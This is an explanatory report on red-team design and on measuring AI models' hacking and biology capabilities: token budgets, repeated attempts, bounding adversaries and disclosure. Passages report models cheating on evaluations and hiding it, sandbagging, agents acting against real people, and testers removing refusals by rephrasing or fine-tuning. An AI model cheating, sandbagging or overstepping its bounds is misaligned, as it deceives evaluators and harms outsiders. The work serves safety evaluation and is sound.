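Suppose the hospital's security office proposes three lures. The first offers nurses an extra day off after a hard winter. An outside criminal could send it, so it passes the second question. It fails the third and fourth because an exhausted nurse might arrange childcare or book a trip, and a notice about the vacation policy or a login renewal would test the same skills. The reviewers reject the offer and suggest that the office show staff real examples of fake rewards instead.

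The second proposal is to have AI write a separate email to each of the 3,000 employees about Monday's rota change. The hospital wants to know how much personalisation raises its click rate, which requires real clicks. But the rota isn't public, so the lure doesn't fit the outside criminal in the attacker profile. The reviewers ask the office to use only public facts about people's work, to invent the sender, and to bar the software from writing about health, family or money. They also want somebody to read every email before it goes out. At two minutes each, 3,000 emails would take 100 hours to check, so the office decides to email only 750 employees, chosen at random, which cuts the checking to 25 hours. Each recipient gets an explanation the same evening, and managers see only department totals. With these changes, the reviewers approve the test.

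In the third proposal, a clone of the finance director's voice phones the ten people in the payroll office and asks for an urgent transfer to a new account. The hospital wants to know whether they follow its rule to call back before changing any bank details. The reviewers first ask for a check of past changes, which deceives nobody. If that turns up no problems, they'll allow the calls on several conditions. The director must agree to the cloning, and the payroll staff must know that test calls will come in the next three months and be free to decline to take part. The caller may not threaten anyone's job, no money can move, and the red team must explain the test as soon as the call ends. An employee passes by hanging up and calling the director back on the number in the hospital directory, even if the voice completely convinced them.

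## Finding how far a capability test understates a model

The hospital can find out how its payroll office handles a cloned voice by calling with one and seeing what people do. A model's failure in a capability evaluation is harder to interpret. A model that doesn't get into a simulated network scores zero whether it lacked the ability or ran out of tokens just before the last step.

The elicitation gap for a task is *s*\* − *s*, where *s* is the model's chance of success in the tester's setup and *s*\* is its chance in the best setup a particular attacker could build. If the model reaches the file on the invented network's locked server in 10% of the institute's runs, and would reach it in 40% of runs with a criminal's better software, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap would be larger for a state agency, and it could be negative for a novice who can't reproduce the institute's setup.

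Nobody can observe *s*\* directly, because nobody has tried every setup. A tester can only improve the setup and see how far the score rises, which gives a minimum for the gap.

### Why a model may score below its ability

The log of a failed run often shows what held the model back:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What the tester can change |
|---|---|---|
| the model describes an attack instead of carrying it out | the prompt | state the task more clearly |
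| the model plans the right command but can't run it | tools and scaffold | add a command line, or software that keeps track of progress |
| the run stops while the model is still making progress | token budget | allow more tokens |
| the model fails, but got in on an earlier run | number of attempts | count successes over many runs |
| the model keeps making the same mistakes with an unfamiliar system | too little training on such tasks | train it further on similar tasks |
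| the model declines, or gives up early for no clear reason | refusal | switch off safeguards or rephrase the request |

AISI cites research in which elicitation, such as better prompts and scaffolds, improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. A score can also understate a model by more after its release, even if the model itself hasn't changed. In 2024, AISI listed developments that should prompt a new test, including web search, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and new agent software from other companies.

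Further training can make an open-weight model better at hacking or remove its refusals, and testers who only use prompts will miss any capability that training would add.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that testers got past this by asking again a few times. Other refusals are easy to miss because the model just does a poor job, so the International Network tells evaluators to read the logs of failed runs. It also warns that a company hosting a model may run a compressed or wrongly configured version, which evaluators can catch by comparing a few early results with the developer's own scores.

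### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

AISI treats each attempt to improve the setup as an experiment. Its researchers choose a baseline, plan the analysis and run a small pilot. They fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the known prompting techniques, such as asking it to reason step by step. They also report the changes that didn't help, so colleagues don't waste time on them.

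This tuning can make a score too high. Suppose the institute tries fifty prompts on the same 24 tasks, and the model solves each task half the time whichever prompt it gets. The best of the fifty scores will probably be 17 or 18 out of 24, purely by luck. If the institute publishes that score, it will report a success rate of over 70% for a model whose true rate is 50%.

AISI's protocol prevents this by splitting tasks into three separate sets, a practice the International Network also recommends. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the score they report. They don't look at the last set until they have finished tuning.

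With 100 tasks, the institute could use 4 for exploring, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. It would choose the best of the fifty prompts on the 72 tuning tasks, and with that prompt the model would then solve about half of the final 24. Scoring on only 24 tasks makes the result less precise, since a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The International Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an institute with thousands of tasks could tune on a much smaller share.

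### What a larger token budget adds

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an experiment on how much models gain from longer runs. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in skills such as breaking into a website. When a model's context filled up, software condensed the earlier work so the model could continue.

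The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of a little over five points per doubling, across between four and five doublings. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million.

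A single run is still cheap, at an average of about $10 with the 50-million limit. But a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $2 run works 2% of the time, each success costs $100. If a $10 run works 25% of the time, the cost falls to $40, but at $40 a run and 40% success it is back to $100. (These figures are invented, but AISI and Irregular both found that the cost falls and then rises.)

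A fixed token budget prevents a model from finishing the hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any model needed. It covers 78 of AISI's tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week.

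AISI also found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 25% on software engineering tasks. On maths and academic tasks the improvement was about 22%, with a limit of 5 million tokens for the academic test, *Humanity's Last Exam*. AISI doesn't specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points, but the paper behind them makes it fairly clear. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the following average gains in points:

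| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam* (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

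The academic score rose by only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so the 22% increase over part of that range must be relative, not a rise of 22 percentage points. The 25% increase for software is almost certainly relative too. The models eventually solved about two thirds of the software tasks, so a 25% increase means a rise from roughly 53% to 66%.

The table also shows that published software scores may be less than 25% too low, because testers often already allow several million tokens on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, which captures most of the gain. HealthBench scores hardly improved with more tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit, and hacking is that kind of work.

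### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations from each of two companies. All six had the same scaffold and budgets, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right. They also reused AISI's results from two sets of hacking tests.

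Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at fairly small budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

AISI compares token budgets by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the horizon on narrow cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in this horizon has been about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore understates the capability of new models more than that of old ones, which makes progress look slower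 than it is.

The pattern has exceptions. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and did not train the models further, so a determined user could probably get better results from any of them.

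### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into a company takes a long series of different steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to complete the whole series. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, or cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

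With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and the newest, Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The 59% must also be a relative gain, since 59 percentage points would be 19 extra steps and the best single run completed only 22 in total. An attacker can get this improvement without special skill by paying for more tokens.

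The best run completed work that would take a human expert about 6 hours, out of an estimated 14 for the whole range. AISI has since raised the estimate for the whole range to about 20 hours. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the 7 steps, and none got past the third.

These results were soon out of date. By May 2026, AISI had tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 10 million, AISI would have recorded no complete attacks.

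Both ranges were much easier than a defended network. UK AISI / CAISI, a joint team from the British institute and its US counterpart, noted that "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The model knows less about the target than a real attacker would, but the range's designers built in a path to the goal, so the model can count on a way through.

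Defenders can change the result considerably. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks. When researchers put Opus 4.6 in charge of the defence, the attacker gained control of none of the 15 machines in a military scenario. In a company scenario, it needed three times as long and gained control of 45% fewer machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers left warning signals when defences put them under pressure.

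AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, describes a network with stronger security controls and no path that its designers had left open on purpose. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on both OpenAI models, and both broke in on every completed run. The Russian news report *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* (Antipov, 2026), whose title means "Twelve attempts, twelve successes", puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes and its cost at about $50. The lowest budget on RAND's scale, $1,000, would pay for about twenty such runs.

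An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved Zero Energy, though it might have with more tokens or a better scaffold. Better elicitation can't raise the two newer models' scores on this range any further, so AISI would need a harder range to find their limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, but didn't solve most of the medium and hard challenges.

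### From one attempt to a hundred

Evaluators call the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds pass@*k*. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the formula is the same as for phishing clicks:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 2%, five attempts give a 9.6% chance of success and a hundred give 86.7%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. A model that lacks the knowledge or skill to find a certain kind of flaw will miss it on every run. Repetition helps mainly when runs fail for different reasons, such as an unlucky choice of where to look first.

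An average over many tasks hides this difference. Imagine three models that each solve 2% of attempts on a set of 100 tasks:

| How the successes are spread | One attempt per task | Five attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance on every task | 2% | 9.6% | 86.7% |
| 20% chance on ten tasks, none on the rest | 2% | 6.7% | 10% |
| certain success on two tasks, none on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

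If you put the average of 2% into the formula, you get the first row for all three models. For the third model, that would overstate the share of tasks it can solve in a hundred attempts by more than a factor of forty. Testers should therefore calculate pass@*k* for each task and then average the results.

An average can also make a model look too weak. In July 2026, the joint British and American team tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on "The Last Ones". The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but on average it got only as far as step 17, about halfway through.

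Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the formula magnifies the uncertainty. GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. An attacker with five independent attempts would then have a chance of between about 29% and 99% of succeeding at least once.

With a fixed token budget, making more attempts also leaves fewer tokens for each one. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget among ten short runs instead of one long run, the success rate on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose only from 67% to 70%, and the short runs did better only once the total budget exceeded 20 million tokens. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget, and three of them did slightly worse on FrontierMath. An attacker with a current model and a long task should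 probably use the budget for a few long runs before trying many short ones.

Long runs may also cost less than in the example budget for the skilled criminal, which priced every token as output and so put an attempt with 100 million tokens at $300. Many of those tokens are text the model reads, and providers charge less for them. At list prices, AISI's runs of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. At $46 each, the money for 18 attempts would pay for about 120, if the criminal ran several at once.

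Finally, pass@*k* counts a success even if the attacker wouldn't recognise it. A hacker usually knows when an attack has worked, because the file opens or the system accepts the password. Someone who asks a model for a laboratory procedure may get one correct answer among ninety-nine wrong ones and be unable to tell which is correct. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points when the software told the model whether it was right, and by 9 points without that feedback.

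### What published results leave out

Readers can estimate an elicitation gap only if the testers describe their setup, and academic papers often don't. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can switch this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full texts about such models stated which setting was used, and 18.4% of all the full texts gave the date of the test.

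The models were often old as well. On an index of general capability, the typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But few papers give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. This smaller figure is based on more reliable data, but researchers who record their dates may also choose their models more carefully.

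About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. Someone who reads that AI can't do a task may not realise that the researchers used a small model with no tools and with reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions a better setup would overturn.

Omissions are common outside academic journals too. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the tests they used, including AI developers' announcements and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

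Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. For a hacking test, readers would also need the results for each task, because an average of 2% could come from any of the three imaginary models in the table.

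## Deciding when a model has been pushed hard enough

A tester can always allow more tokens, write a better scaffold or train the model for another week. Nobody can observe a model's best possible score, so the tester needs some other reason to stop. The usual rule is to put in at least as much effort as the strongest plausible attacker would. If the model still fails at the task, weaker attackers should fail with it too.

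### The bounding adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains the reasoning behind this rule. A developer can't test a model by giving it to real terrorists, so it uses a *bounding adversary* instead, in this case a red team at least as dangerous as the terrorists. The developer then treats the red team's best result as an upper limit on what the terrorists could achieve.

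Whether a red team can stand in for real attackers depends on how its labour and skill compare with theirs. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled. The same team's results wouldn't put an upper limit on what a state agency with a thousand specialists could do, so a tester has to name the attackers that a result covers.

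Which attackers count as plausible depends on the harm. For new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a realistic team as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. For better-known weapons, it covers people with only a basic technical education.

European rules contain a similar standard. AI companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. Matching attackers' capabilities is riskier than exceeding them, because a tester who slightly underestimates the attacker will use too weak a red team.

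The rule covers what people do with a model, but not sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. A larger red team may not notice this. Further training on similar tasks can remove the behaviour, but only if the model also holds back during that training and is penalised for it. Redwood judged in its post that the models of the time were incapable of sandbagging on selected tasks, but Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

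### Why open weights make the rule harder to apply

A developer that runs a model on its own servers only has to set an upper bound on what attackers could do in the next few months. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, the red team can repeat the test with it. If the new result is worrying, the developer can tighten its filters or withdraw the model. Redwood Research adds that this holds only if the software stays secure, since a thief who copies the parameters can use the model as if it were open-weight.

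With an open-weight release, the red team has to stand in for everyone who will ever work on the model, including people using methods not yet invented. Redwood doubts that a developer can build a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps, but outsiders may be able to put the knowledge back. In October 2026 AISI found that such filtering worked for open-weight protein models, but that its effects didn't necessarily survive further training.

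The problem shrinks somewhat as better models come out. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At that pace, an attacker will usually gain more by switching to a newer model than by spending a year on an old one. A developer can therefore concentrate on the period when its model is among the best that anyone can download.

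### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. The attacker could collect specialist data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

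The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then made one version for biology, trained on specialist questions and web browsing, and another for hacking, trained on 264 challenges from security competitions. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had rated below its "High" danger level. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from other companies.

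The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about planning an attack, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored human experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the others.

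The hacking version's gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and on five simulated networks neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints. The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful runs and using a scaffold that chose among several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points. By extrapolating from repeated attempts, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be feasible for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

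This red team had OpenAI's own training methods, which very few criminals could match, but it may still have underestimated what a real attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, that their training sets were small, and that they didn't put the filtered biology documents back. An attacker with less money but a better scaffold might have got further at hacking.

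The comparison with other open-weight models is easier to trust. The researchers didn't give those models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Even so, they found only a small addition in biology. They warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could each add a little and together make attackers much more capable.

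### What $36 of computing added

An experiment led by Princeton University produced a larger gain on a much smaller budget. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imaginary attacker less than $36 of computing, or eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. The attacker started with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and got no help from outside experts or stronger models.

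The attacker could improve the hacking agent in five ways:

- run it again after a failure
- allow it more steps per run
- have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- train the model on its own successful runs
- have the model redesign the scaffold.

The researchers used 90 exercises from a hacking competition for high school students, 54 for practice and 36 for the final score. At the start, the agent solved 58% of the final exercises in a single attempt. The best method within the budget raised this success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Rewriting the instructions after each failure worked better than simply trying again.

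Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because the starting figure counts one attempt and the improved figure counts a success in any of several. This is fair if the attacker can start over. Someone trying to crack a stolen file can make as many copies as they like, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. If failed attempts affect later ones, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing. Wei and colleagues therefore want testers to assess the two kinds of target separately.

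Training on 33 successful runs for five rounds improved the agent, but after ten rounds its answers had become less varied, so additional attempts helped less. A tester who trains a model for longer and sees no improvement may have trained it badly.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's. The Princeton-led team improved an older model on fairly easy exercises, starting from one attempt. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work with tools, and its researchers counted success in any of twelve attempts, so the starting score already included the easy gains. A tester can't infer from spending how much a score can still improve. Wei and colleagues instead recommend allowing more attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and showing readers that it has.

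### What newer models have changed

The altered gpt-oss failed mostly because of ordinary errors. It misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. More hacking practice did little to fix these problems, and a larger token budget helps little if the model stops early.

Newer models keep making progress for much longer, and even the open-weight Kimi K3 has completed "The Last Ones" once. (OpenAI used other networks, so the comparison with gpt-oss is only rough.) So a 2025 result showing that fine-tuning and extra attempts added little is weak evidence about a current model.

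Testers also run out of difficult tasks. AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks has six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. The testers had pushed both models hard enough to show that they could do such tasks, but the scores didn't establish an upper bound on their abilities.

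Even a well-equipped institute may push a model less hard than an attacker would. When AISI compared open-weight and closed models, it didn't tune its setup to the open-weight ones, and it says it probably underestimated them slightly. That is acceptable for measuring a trend, but a developer trying to show that its open-weight model is safe to release would need to do more.

### Conditions that flatter the model

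A score can also be too high for the attacker it represents, most simply because the model finds the answer instead of working it out. Solutions to many public hacking challenges are online, so Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for websites that published them, and they blocked those sites. They also blocked pages containing the secret text that proves a challenge has been solved, and most pages that mentioned a challenge by name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

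Later models have cheated more persistently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched for published solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise, or probed the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, and AISI reads the logs to make sure that no successful cheating inflates its published scores. Asking the models afterwards isn't enough, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

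Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, and the logs show that it looked up the answer in six of the 20. If the tester counts those six as failures, the success rate is 14%. That may be too low, since the model might have solved some of them without looking up the answer. The tester should report both 14% and 20%, or repeat the six runs after blocking access to the answer.

Internet access makes a test harder to control. Real attackers have it, so AISI has allowed it in tests that also switch off developers' filters. During one such test in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A tester who wants realistic access therefore needs containment and monitoring as well as a list of blocked websites.

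Hints that are realistic for a professional can be too generous for a novice, who wouldn't know which machine to attack next.

Weak targets and missing defenders also raise scores, so success on AISI's early ranges shows only that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network. The tester can correct for this by adding defenders or narrowing the claim. Reducing the token budget would be a poor correction, because it would give the simulated attacker fewer resources without making the network better defended.

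### Do developers push hard enough?

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the leading companies didn't push their models hard enough to show what they could do. He also said the companies' reports rarely explained why the results showed that the models were safe.

His examples of weak elicitation involve large differences:

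| Test | Developer's result | Result with a different setup or scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| a Meta model on one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% (other researchers) |
| a Google DeepMind model on AI research tasks | about 0.15 with one attempt | about 0.72 with several attempts (Google DeepMind) |

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the companies didn't publish enough for a systematic check. The examples show that the error can be large, but not how often it is. He adds that Meta's model still wasn't dangerous despite the better result, but that Meta was wrong to argue that its tests had ruled out danger.

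OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, but it didn't explain why the model was still below the "High" level. That omission is hard to excuse, since an explanation would have been easy to add. It also affects the gpt-oss study, which used o3 as its main comparison. If OpenAI was wrong to place o3 below "High", the finding that gpt-oss is generally weaker than o3 is much less reassuring.

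Some company documents do give more detail. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared reports from eight developers. At least one report described flexible token limits for hacking tests and biology tests scored by success within five attempts. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to publishing risk reports that explain its reasoning, and the company aims to have outsiders review them.

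But Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Stein-Perlman had asked companies to say what results would change their minds, and his criticism still holds on that point. Other companies do no better. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

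Weak elicitation matters most when a company argues that its model can't do something. Underestimating the model's capabilities matters less if the company already assumes the model is dangerous and relies on safeguards instead.

### Fixed and open-ended budgets

AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit because a fixed budget makes old and new models comparable. It also keeps the limit because, without it, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage.

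An attacker has no reason to stop at the tester's budget limit. To estimate risk, the tester should raise the budget until the score levels off or until the attacker in the profile would run out of money. If the score is still rising when the tester stops, the final score is only a minimum. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", below which a failure would be weak evidence about the model's ability.

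A tester can run both kinds of test by recording the score at 2.5 million tokens and then letting the same runs continue. The early score is suited to charting progress and the final score to deciding on release, so a developer misuses the chart by citing it as evidence that a model is safe.

Testers can save money by repeating tasks fewer times, without shortening each run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that stops repeating a task when the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials, it avoided 57–97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when the success rate seems to be below 1%, because a single rare success may be what testers are looking for. The software determines how many runs are enough, but not whether each run had enough tokens.

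### When to test again

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring were well above even that trend. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research.

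These estimates used budgets of 2 to 2.5 million tokens. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the same were true of the 4.7-month trend, its doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

A tester can turn a doubling time into a retest date. Suppose breaking into the hospital's network would take an expert eight hours, and the best model available to the attacker reliably completes two-hour tasks. The model would have to improve by a factor of four. If the doubling time is *d* and the safety margin is a factor of *m*, the margin lasts

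*t* = *d* × log₂ *m*.

| Safety margin | 8-month doubling | 4.7-month doubling | 2.9-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 2 | 8 months | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| factor of 4 | 16 months | 9.4 months | 5.9 months |
| factor of 8 | 24 months | 14.1 months | 8.8 months |

The hospital should retest well before the margin runs out. Retesting after half the calculated time is reasonable, because AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% in three months. Under the earlier 8-month estimate, the margin would have lasted 16 months, so the hospital would have retested after 8 months, just before the 9.4 months that the later estimate allows. With the fastest doubling time in the table, the hospital would retest after about three months.

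Even this may be too slow, because AISI's trend measures the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and an attacker who can retry needs much less reliability than that. But AISI's tasks have no defenders, so a real network may take longer to breach than the formula suggests.

The formula describes attackers who keep switching to better models. A particular model doesn't improve on a schedule, so its developer should retest when something changes, such as a new version, a much better scaffold or a large drop in price. A fixed retest date is still useful in case nobody notices a change.

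### A worked stopping rule

Suppose the institute from the earlier examples wants to know whether an open-weight model could get a criminal to the file on the locked server. The criminal has one attempt, because a failure would set off alarms. Before testing, the institute writes down the claim it hopes to support, which is that the chance of success is below 10%. It then follows five steps:

1. **Raise the token budget.** Double it until two doublings in a row add almost nothing, or until the budget exceeds what the criminal could afford.
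2. **Change the setup.** Read the failed runs, then try other prompts, tools and scaffolds, and further training if the criminal could do it. After any clear improvement, return to step 1.
3. **Stop early if the model succeeds often.** If honest successes already put the rate clearly above 10%, more effort won't rescue the claim.
4. **Freeze the setup and measure.** Run it on a fresh version of the network that nobody used for tuning.
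5. **Set a retest date**, along with the events that would bring it forward.

The path to the file has 12 stages. In invented results from ten runs at each budget, the model never reaches the file, so the institute tracks how far it gets:

| Tokens per run | Average stages completed |
|---|---|
| 12.5 million | 4.1 |
| 25 million | 5.6 |
| 50 million | 6.9 |
| 100 million | 7.1 |
| 200 million | 7.2 |

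The curve is nearly flat after 50 million tokens, but this doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. Wei and colleagues saw agents run the same command over and over, a problem that no token budget can fix. The institute finds the same problem in its logs and adds software that keeps notes on failed approaches. The average rises to 8.8 stages, so the institute retests the budgets. This time the curve flattens at 100 million tokens, and two more weeks of work bring no improvement.

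The number of runs needed for the final measurement depends on the claim. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. To get the upper limit below 10%, the institute needs 29 failures in a row. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with one open-weight model costs $46, so 29 runs would cost about $1,300. One success in those 29 runs would raise the limit to about 15%, and the institute could no longer claim a rate below 10%. It can't add runs until the figure looks better, unless it planned for this from the start.

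Testing costs much more if the criminal can start over. With 18 independent attempts, the chance of success per attempt would have to be below 0.6% to keep the overall chance of success below 10%. To show this, the institute would need 512 attempts without a success, at a cost of about $24,000. That is more than the criminal's budget of $10,000, because the criminal needs only one success and the institute has to show that successes are rare.

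If the institute runs out of money while the score is still rising, it should publish the result as a minimum. It can't claim that the model is incapable of the attack. Whether to release the model anyway depends partly on how much harm a false alarm would do.

### What a report must disclose

Reports often omit the people as well as the setup. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' background, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and also asked for more openness. For a reader to judge whether the testers pushed a model hard enough, a report needs at least:

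- the attacker profile, and the result that would have changed the conclusion
- the model version, the date, and whether safeguards were on
- the scaffold, tools, internet access and any further training
- the tokens per run and attempts per task, with scores at several budgets
- any hints, resets or missing defenders
- how the testers looked for cheating and how they counted it
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and what access they had
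- why the testing stopped, and when it will be repeated.

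## Choosing the attacker for a test of AI safeguards

A company with a six-person red team is about to launch a chatbot behind a filter. It needs to know how well the filter works, regardless of what the model could do without it. The team can try a list of known jailbreaks or study the filter and look for new ones, and these two tests can give opposite results.

### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a safeguard

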